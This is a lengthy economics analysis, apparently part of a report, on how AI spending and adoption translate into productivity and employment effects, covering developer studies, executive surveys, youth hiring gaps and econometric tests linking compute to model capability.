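That last step wrongly puts a 175% gain in output per hour into a formula that takes a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. With 64% in the formula, the national gain is about 7%. It could reach 12% if people bought more of this work as it got cheaper, keeping their total spending on it constant.

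| Assumptions | National gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's calculation | 20% |
| 64% saving instead of the 175% gain | 7.2% |
| Saving at the level in the experiment, with no further model progress | 5.1% |
| 64% saving, but AI is worth paying for on only 23% of the tasks | 1.7% |
| Acemoglu's inputs: 27% saving, worth paying for on 23% of the tasks | 0.7% |

After the correction, five more years of model progress add only about two percentage points, because in the formula better models speed up the same fifth of all tasks. However fast that fifth gets, the other four-fifths take as long as before. The assumed share of tasks where AI is worth paying for matters more. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, where a business might have to install cameras. Merali replaced it with 100% because answering a chat question costs almost nothing.

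Newer agents have made two of these assumptions outdated, with opposite effects on the forecast. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 estimate of what language models could help with, and agents can now do many tasks that models couldn't do then. Doubling that share would double the national gain. But agents use far more compute than a chatbot, so their cost is no longer negligible. At one software company, spending on a single coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. That is still small compared with a programmer's salary, but it would be a large cost for lower-paid work.

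Other forecasts differ even more. Princeton (2026), in notes on work by the economist Nick Bloom, lists estimates from 0.5% extra growth over a whole decade (Acemoglu) to 10–20% growth every year (Dario Amodei of Anthropic). An experiment with half-hour tasks can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't measure what happens to the time people save.

### Twice the code, a little more software

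Software is the best field for tracing a productivity gain from the worker to the firm, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. A programmer saves changes to the code, then bundles them into a pull request for colleagues to review. Eventually the team publishes a release, a version that people can use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their pull requests within a year. They met the target in the tenth month. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

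AI probably caused only part of that. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI with coworkers whose use hadn't changed, and their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, give about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. Those methods may understate AI's effect, because they attribute much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI. The developers don't seem to have hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got larger.

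When forecasting from compute, the timing of productivity gains matters as much as their size. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases, though this comparison is imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last one. Practice with the tools may still matter as much as having the newest model.

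Reviewers became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to most of the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, though this measure wouldn't capture problems that take years to appear. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, since the company was keen on AI and put no limit on its use.

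A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), shows what happens after review. It used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

| Stage | Increase after adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
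| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The number of new apps also rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps didn't increase. Either the extra apps weren't very good or customers hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly extra code substitutes for human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that having much more of one barely makes up for a shortage of the other. If a product needs code and human review in equal measure, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. After the 2.8-fold increase, more computing power for writing code is nearly worthless, while a model that people trust to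 review code could be very valuable.

Earlier tools had smaller effects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 30 million sets of code changes by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but raised the amount of code developers contributed by only 3.6%.

### What finance chiefs report

Most firms don't have records as detailed as a software company's, so economists survey executives. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks of 734 executives, mostly finance chiefs, on how AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. Their answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025, and they expected another 1.8% in 2026.

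When the survey asked directly about output per worker, executives reported larger gains for 2025, about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference arises mostly because staff work faster before the firm earns more from it. The directly reported gains for 2025 closely match the revenue-based gains expected for 2026, which would fit a lag of about a year. But the 2026 figures were only expectations, and executives may overestimate how much AI has helped.

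Revenue is an awkward measure for a national forecast. Revenue gains were largest at firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers. Some of these firms' new customers probably came from competitors, and a sale that moves from one firm to another adds nothing to national output.

Other executives reported smaller gains in an international survey. According to NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, 89% said AI had made no difference to labour productivity over three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, less than the American finance chiefs expected in 2026 alone.

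### National productivity figures

US productivity grew about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since 2020. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%, so a single quarter is a poor basis for any claim about AI.

Productivity grew 2.4% over the full year. That is well above the 1.5% average of 2007–2019, but almost the same as the 2.3% average since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT. A forecast that ignored AI and extended the recent average would have been off by 0.1 percentage points.

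These numbers also put an upper limit on AI's effect. If growth would have fallen back to 1.5% without AI, then AI added 0.9 points, half of what the finance chiefs expected for 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because the building boom also raised measured output per worker and something other than AI had already lifted growth after 2019. AI could have added more only if productivity would otherwise have grown more slowly than it did before the pandemic.

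Comparing industries is a better test, because a general improvement in the economy should help all of them. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by AI exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or help with. The most exposed group consists of information, finance, and professional and business services, and the least exposed includes construction, utilities, transport and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but it also did so before generative AI, and the trends have stayed fairly steady. If AI were making a large difference, the gap in growth rates should have widened.

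AI could still be having a small effect on productivity. The finance chiefs' answers imply a productivity gain of about 0.8% in finance in 2025 and smaller gains in construction and manufacturing. Normal variation between industries can easily hide a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. Gains in services are also hard to measure because statisticians often infer output from revenue, so a law firm that passes its savings on to clients may seem to produce less.

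### Why productivity can dip first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a reason for the delay. A major new technology requires firms to retrain staff, redesign jobs and change how departments work together. This work is an investment because it raises later output, but national accounts mostly don't count the work itself as output. Firms therefore appear to use more labour for the same result, and measured productivity falls below the true level. When the investment starts to raise output, the accounts record the extra output but mostly not the investment that produced it, so measured productivity growth is too high.

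In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them stop serving customers and reorganise the firm around AI. The new system makes workers 5% more productive in the second year and 10% more productive from the third, when the five return to their old jobs.

| Year | Serving customers | Reorganising | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
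|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 99.8 | 104.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls 5% in the first year, then rises 16% over the next two, although the actual improvement is 10%. AI would therefore look like a failure in year 1, and extending the trend from year 1 to year 3 would produce a forecast that is far too high.

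The hidden investment that accompanied computers and software was large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting it would have put US total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

The J-curve is risky for forecasters to rely on because it can explain away any lack of gains. If firms really are in the dip, they should be putting a lot of money or staff time into reorganising. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the typical large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the typical small one $357. Both amounts are tiny compared with the 5% of the workforce in the example. Staff may be spending many more hours that aren't in any budget, but national productivity hasn't dipped either. Most firms may not have started the expensive work of reorganising.

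### How long earlier technologies took

The usual comparison is with electricity in factories. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), noted that the first central power stations opened in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. Annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked about half of that increase to electric motors.

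Computers took a little over two decades to speed up US productivity growth. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Between 1995 and 2004, US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year, up from about 1.5% a year over the previous two decades. By 2004, output per hour was roughly an eighth higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. Growth then fell back to about that rate, so even a very successful technology raised it only temporarily.

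Individual firms saw results sooner. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large, which they attributed to the reorganisation that accompanied the computers. This is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because it counts the years from a firm's investment rather than from the technology's invention.

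Heavy use doesn't guarantee that the people who paid for the equipment will profit. British railway investment peaked at about 7% of GDP in 1847. Passenger journeys more than doubled between 1844 and 1850, but railway shares fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak. Investors in telecoms around 2000 also lost money, even though internet traffic kept growing after many of the companies that laid the cables had collapsed.

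### Could AI be faster?

The best reason to expect a shorter delay is that most firms can start using AI without a large purchase. A firm can subscribe to a model in an afternoon and use it on computers it already owns, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 had to install wiring and motors, and often waited for an old building to wear out. Baslandze and colleagues find that extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the gains that finance chiefs expect from AI, compared with roughly half of productivity growth in the computer boom of the 1990s.

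Models also improve while firms are learning to use them, so an early adopter doesn't have to replace old equipment to benefit. Agents might do some of the reorganising, such as rewriting an old database that no employee wants to work on. Nobody has yet measured how much time this saves across a whole firm.

But renting removes only the wait for equipment. The firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied could also buy computers quickly, and still needed years to get most of the benefit. Existing systems already seem to slow AI down much as shafts and belts slowed electrification. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Software is also an unusually easy case, because a computer can test much of the work automatically. A hospital that wants to change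 how it treats patients needs approval from doctors, insurers and regulators, and a faster model doesn't speed up that approval.

AI seems unlikely to take as long as electricity did to raise productivity, since some programmers became more productive within months. But the evidence doesn't support expecting a large national gain within a year or two of the spending. If a firm adopts AI seriously in 2026 and follows the pattern for computers, its workers will speed up almost at once, its revenue may respond in 2027, and the full benefit will arrive around 2031–2033. By then, AI equipment bought in 2026 will have only 13–24% of its value left, at the 25% yearly depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume. Owners of AI chips therefore need customers much sooner than railway companies, which could wait a decade for traffic and still have most of their track intact.

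## From use to employment

Employment could rise or fall even if a productivity forecast is right. When each worker produces more, employers need fewer people for the same output, but they may also sell more at lower prices or create new kinds of work. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) describes the net effect as still uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). It says studies can't settle the question yet because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI is still modest.

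### How a 20% productivity gain affects jobs

Suppose 100 bookkeepers each look after 10 clients and charge each client $60 a week. AI then lets each bookkeeper look after 12 clients, a gain of 20%. If wages are the only cost and competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $50.

*workers needed = clients ÷ clients per worker*

The number of clients depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%.

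| Elasticity | Clients at $50 | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 1,095 | 91 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 120 |

So the same productivity gain removes 17 jobs or adds 20, depending on how much demand for bookkeeping rises when the price falls. The result also depends on how much of the saving firms pass on to customers. If they pass on half and charge $55, an elasticity of 2 leaves 99 jobs instead of 120. If they keep charging $60, they need 83 bookkeepers whatever the elasticity.

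French firms expect something closer to that last case. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years and did not expect to cut their prices much (Genre and Parpais).

Total employment may not fall by as much as bookkeeping employment. Clients who save $10 a week can spend it on something else, which supports jobs there. AI also creates tasks, so if 91 bookkeepers remain and firms hire nine people to check the AI's work, total employment is back at 100.

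Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that employment and sales rose at French firms after they adopted AI. The effect on jobs was positive for some uses, such as computer security, and negative for others, such as administrative work. But the data are from 2017–2020, before generative AI, and some of the new sales may have come from competitors that then needed fewer people.

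### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of job losses is about early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5–5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how easily a language model could automate each task, and compared the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with the rest.

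Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Total employment in the age group fell only about 2%, because the less exposed jobs grew, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Some people who would once have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead. Each person who does so widens the gap by both shrinking the exposed group and enlarging the other. For example, if two groups start with 100 workers each and five people move from one to the other, a gap of almost 10% appears even though nobody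 is out of work.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, judging by conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It was flat or rising where people tend to use AI as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the gap, since a general slump in hiring wouldn't obviously be worse in occupations where AI is used to automate tasks.

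The gap may be much smaller nationwide. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and its sample has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points behind in a large Census Bureau survey, too little to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a very similar gap, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

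Hiring in France follows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen 28.3% in the most exposed occupations since November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap is smaller for older workers.

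Young people in the exposed occupations also leave their jobs less often. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the number of permanent contracts ending fell 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. An exposed occupation that used to gain and lose 100 young workers a year would now gain about 72 and lose 77, so it would shrink by only five a year despite offering 28 fewer openings. This helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

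The French and American figures aren't directly comparable, because the French 28% is a fall in hiring and the American 19% is a shortfall in the number of people employed. Le Monde Informatique puts the French decline at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. If that is the whole decline in the exposed occupations, about a quarter of it would have happened even if hiring in them had followed the same trend as in the least exposed occupations.

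A Swedish study with better coverage found a smaller effect. It used official records of the entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. The study compared people at the same employer, which removes the effect of problems that hit a company's whole staff, such as losing a big customer.

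### Canada, Denmark and call centres

Statistics Canada found no broad effect of AI on hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little AI exposure (Head Topics, 2026), which suggests that something other than AI was reducing it, though AI could still have had a smaller effect in a few occupations.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) measured the use of AI itself in Denmark. It linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the results ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. This is strong evidence against large early effects on people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people employers never hired.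 The surveys also came before capable agents.

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the people who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

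The Philippines, a major centre for this work, seems to be an exception. Its industry association says member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figure also counts other outsourced office work. But both findings could be correct if companies are automating some calls and moving others to cheaper countries.

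### What else could explain weak junior hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examine higher rates as an alternative to AI as an explanation for weak hiring of young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, up to June 2026.

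| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | Yes |
| Remote work | 15 | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | No |
| All three | 8 | No |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

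Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic, which they may since have been correcting, can't explain most of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the gap barely changed, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller.

The dispute about remote work is harder to settle. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They think the results differ because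 Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

No adjustment in the table measures offshoring directly. However, the gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers' jobs, which companies would struggle to move abroad. The call-centre figures also suggest that offshoring is only part of the explanation, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila wouldn't reduce the world total.

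Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. If employers find recent graduates less well prepared, hiring in exposed jobs would fall even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Adjusting for education would then remove some of AI's real effect. They also find a gap among occupations that employ few graduates. Their data can't show which interpretation is right, so a forecaster should treat 9–18 points as the range for this sample.

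The AI explanation is hardest to reconcile with evidence from before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decline had already begun by then. The ADP data are consistent with this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the early pandemic, and has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT.

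Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that those 13 points only brought exposed jobs back to their pre-pandemic position. If the decline were a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against a temporary pandemic effect, but a weaker one against a slower change that began around 2020, such as remote work. The relative decline averaged about 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT and 0.4 after. Extending the earlier trend from November 2022 would have predicted the 2026 gap quite well without any knowledge of AI.

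### Did job changes follow the spending?

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the decline could follow new models, adoption or spending on computing power, and existing studies don't separate these well. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) give the clearest date for the decline, using résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. AI World reports that junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

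That is surprisingly early, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and firms had hardly had time to reorganise around it. Managers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or the firms that adopted AI may already have been cutting back.

The slowdown in junior hiring also came before most of the spending. The five largest hyperscalers' combined capital spending was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022 and grew quickly only from 2024. Sales of AI chips surged in 2023, but many of those chips can't have been running in the first quarter. So the spending boom probably didn't start the slowdown, although it could have prolonged it.

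| Study | Measure of AI | Timing of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure | Gap widens steadily from late 2022 to June 2026 |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Exposure, plus firms' reported use | Change between November 2022 and March 2026 |
| Swedish register study | Exposure | Data end in June 2025 |
| Statistics Canada | Exposure | No broad effect found by 2026 |
| Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum | Adoption, inferred from job advertisements | Junior hiring slows from early 2023 |
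| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' reported use | No significant effect by 2024 |
| Revelio Labs | None | Decline begins after December 2023 |

None of these studies links jobs to the amount of compute. Exposure is a fixed rating of an occupation and doesn't change when a company buys more chips. Comparing jobs by exposure can therefore show that exposed jobs did worse after a certain date, but not that spending came first or that more spending would have made the decline larger.

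The size of the gap doesn't seem to track compute closely either. It was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, an increase of about 0.4 points a month, compared with nearly 0.5 points a month from November 2022 to July 2025. Meanwhile, the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year and its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. If employers respond to new capacity only after a year or two, the effect of that growth may not have appeared yet. (The first version of the paper gave a headline figure of 13%, but it used a different method, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates the change.)

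Adoption fits the evidence somewhat better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 19% in the states with the highest use, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. But the high-use states may have more technology companies and more remote work. ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so researchers can't check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that stopped hiring.

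### Which labour figures should move first

A company that expects to need fewer people will usually cancel a vacancy before it dismisses anyone. Cancelling costs almost nothing, whereas layoffs can involve severance pay and the loss of people who know how the company works. The effects should therefore reach different labour statistics in roughly this order:

| Series | Why it moves then | What else can move it |
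|---|---|---|
| Junior vacancies in exposed occupations | Employers can withdraw them at once | Interest rates, a weak economy, advertisements that employers don't intend to fill |
| Hiring of young people | Most of them need a new job, while older workers already have one | Fewer people leaving their jobs |
| Number of young people employed in exposed occupations | It changes only as hires fall short of departures | Young people choosing other careers |
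| Layoffs in exposed occupations | Employers first let staff leave without replacing them | Recessions, and cuts that help to pay for hardware |
| Total unemployment | The affected group is small, and many find other work | Almost everything else in the economy |

Job advertisements provide the earliest figures, but also the least reliable. In Sweden, the overall fall in advertisements was mostly due to a weak economy, according to AlphaGalileo. AI also makes advertisements easier to write, so employers may post more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill. Because a weak economy tends to reduce vacancies in both exposed and less exposed occupations, a forecaster should compare junior vacancies between the two groups. The forecaster should then check whether hiring follows.

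Public data make it difficult to link AI use to employment. Soto and colleagues recommend watching job openings and layoffs in the information industry, along with unemployment and labour-force participation among 20- to 24-year-olds. Participation matters because someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. But many programmers work in professional and technical services, so figures for the information industry alone exclude them.

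Layoffs may not always come late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have risen among exposed workers with degrees. Pay has moved little so far. They found no clear difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs. However, their data exclude bonuses and shares, which employers can cut more easily.

There is no clear effect on unemployment yet. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports research that found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Even a large fall in junior hiring would be hard to see in the national rate. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is at most about 0.6% of all employment, and growth in less exposed jobs offset most of it, leaving a net fall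 of under 0.2%. If all of those workers had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Furman's simulation suggests that the building boom lowered the rate by about 0.1 points. A forecaster who waits for total unemployment to rise could therefore miss several years of weaker junior hiring.

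## Testing whether spending moves first

Forecasters can also test directly whether past spending improves forecasts of capability, productivity or jobs, without tracing each link between spending and its effects. Economists have standard methods for this, but these work poorly on national AI data because there has been only one boom. Comparing labs or studying sudden changes in chip supply would be more informative, but researchers have done little of either so far.

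### Setting up a fair test

Whether spending on a data centre seems to come before a gain in capability can depend on which date is used for the spending. Suppose a lab announces a data centre in January 2024, pays for most of the chips in June 2025, releases a much better model in July 2025 and switches the chips on in December 2025. The announcement and the payment come before the model, but the chips can't have helped to train it because they weren't running yet. To test whether compute improves capability, a forecaster should therefore use the switch-on date. The announcement date is better for testing what buyers expected, and the payment date is better for measuring the effect of the building boom on GDP.

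Another problem is that two steadily growing series correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. If one grows 70% a year and the other 40%, their correlation over 19 quarters is 0.99. On a logarithmic scale it is exactly 1, and it stays at 1 if one series is shifted by a year or two, so correlation can't reveal the delay either. The usual remedy is to compare growth rates. If compute tends to grow unusually fast about a year before capability does, steady growth in both can't explain it. But removing the trends also removes some of the evidence for any real long-run connection.

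A given percentage increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at any level, so the test should compare the points gained in a year with the percentage growth of compute.

The forecaster then makes two forecasts, one from capability's own past and one that also uses spending, and compares their errors on data that neither has used. Epoch AI's study of whether capability has accelerated is a good example to follow. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the ECI scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later scores. It then repeated the process, adding one more model to the data each time. It chose a six-month horizon as its main measure in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever horizon favoured a particular curve. None of the eight curves used compute, so adding a ninth that does would directly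 test whether compute improves the forecast.

The delay between spending and its effect should also be chosen before looking at the data. Someone who tries four measures of spending, three measures of capability and eight possible delays has 96 combinations, and about five of them will look significant at the 5% level by chance. A better way to choose the delay is to add up how long the steps take. If chips take three to six months to go into service, and training and testing a model takes perhaps another six, an effect should appear after roughly 9–12 months. An effect at some other delay shouldn't count as a success.

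A forecaster who joins old ECI scores to new ones might find an acceleration that comes only from a change in how the index is calculated. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the new method, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the new scores depend on how that method treats perfect benchmark results.

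### Granger tests and local projections

The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a formal comparison of the two forecasts. With quarterly data and four lags, meaning values from the previous four quarters, the equation is

*yₜ = c + a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + a₄yₜ₋₄ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + b₄xₜ₋₄ + error*

Here y is growth in capability and x is growth in spending. If all four b's are zero, past spending growth does not improve a forecast based on past capability growth alone. The test measures how strong the evidence is against all four being zero.

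A significant result means only that x helped to predict y. The series that moves first may not cause the other, as in Tobin's model economies.

Local projections, which the economist Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005, trace how an effect builds up. The researcher runs a separate regression for each delay h:

*yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ₋₁ = cₕ + βₕ × shockₜ + controls + error*

In this equation y is the level of capability, and the shock is an unexpected change in spending. With quarterly data, β₄ is the effect after a year and β₈ the effect after two. If spending leads capability by a year, β should stay near zero at first and rise at around h = 4.

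Finding a suitable shock is hard. The gap between a company's capex and its earlier guidance is one candidate, but companies often overspend because demand for AI is stronger than they expected, and that demand may reflect better models. Microsoft's cut in October 2026 is more useful because it followed late deliveries by other companies.

### What 19 quarters can show

There are 19 quarters from the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2026. The first four serve only as lags, which leaves 15 to explain. The Granger equation has nine numbers to estimate: four a's, four b's and the constant. The test therefore has 15 − 9 = 6 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the size of the errors.

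With so little data, spending would be significant at the 5% level only if its four lags removed about 75% of the squared error that remains after using capability's own past. Four lags of an irrelevant series would remove about 40% on average. A real but moderate effect would therefore usually fail the test, and an effect that passed would probably look larger than it was.

Extra precautions reduce the degrees of freedom further. Converting the data to growth rates removes one more quarterly observation and leaves five degrees of freedom. Adding four lags of interest rates as well leaves one.

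Fixing the delay in advance also reduces the number of coefficients to estimate. A regression with last quarter's capability, spending from a year earlier and a constant has only three, so it keeps 12 degrees of freedom. Monthly data would add observations but not much information, because they would still cover a single boom.

Productivity is even harder to test, because its normal variation is large compared with AI's likely effect. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and quarterly growth, expressed at an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The average over 19 quarters would have a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, about twice the effect. Shrinking the standard error to half the effect would take about 280 quarters, or 70 years, of data.

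### The chip surge of 2023

The best real test case began with a surge in chip sales in 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold that year. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had been rising by 8.3 points a year, but rose by 15.5 points a year from April 2024, almost 90% faster. Measured from the middle of 2023, capability growth sped up about nine months after the surge in chip sales, which is close to the delay that installation, training and testing would suggest.

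The date of the acceleration is very uncertain, however. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the change could have come anywhere from three months before the middle of the surge to 13 months after it. The estimate depends on only 17 record-setting models, and GPT-4 strongly influences it. The record rose by less than two points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Labs may have been waiting for chips, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up.

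Larger final training runs don't explain much of the later progress. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, used only about 30% more training compute than GPT-4. GPT-5 used about three times as much as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a gain of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. At that rate, the extra training compute would account for only seven or eight of the 24 points. So if the new chips mattered, they probably helped more by running experiments and models than by making final training runs larger.

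The rival explanation is reasoning training. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The two trend lines also differ by almost five points in September 2024, about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

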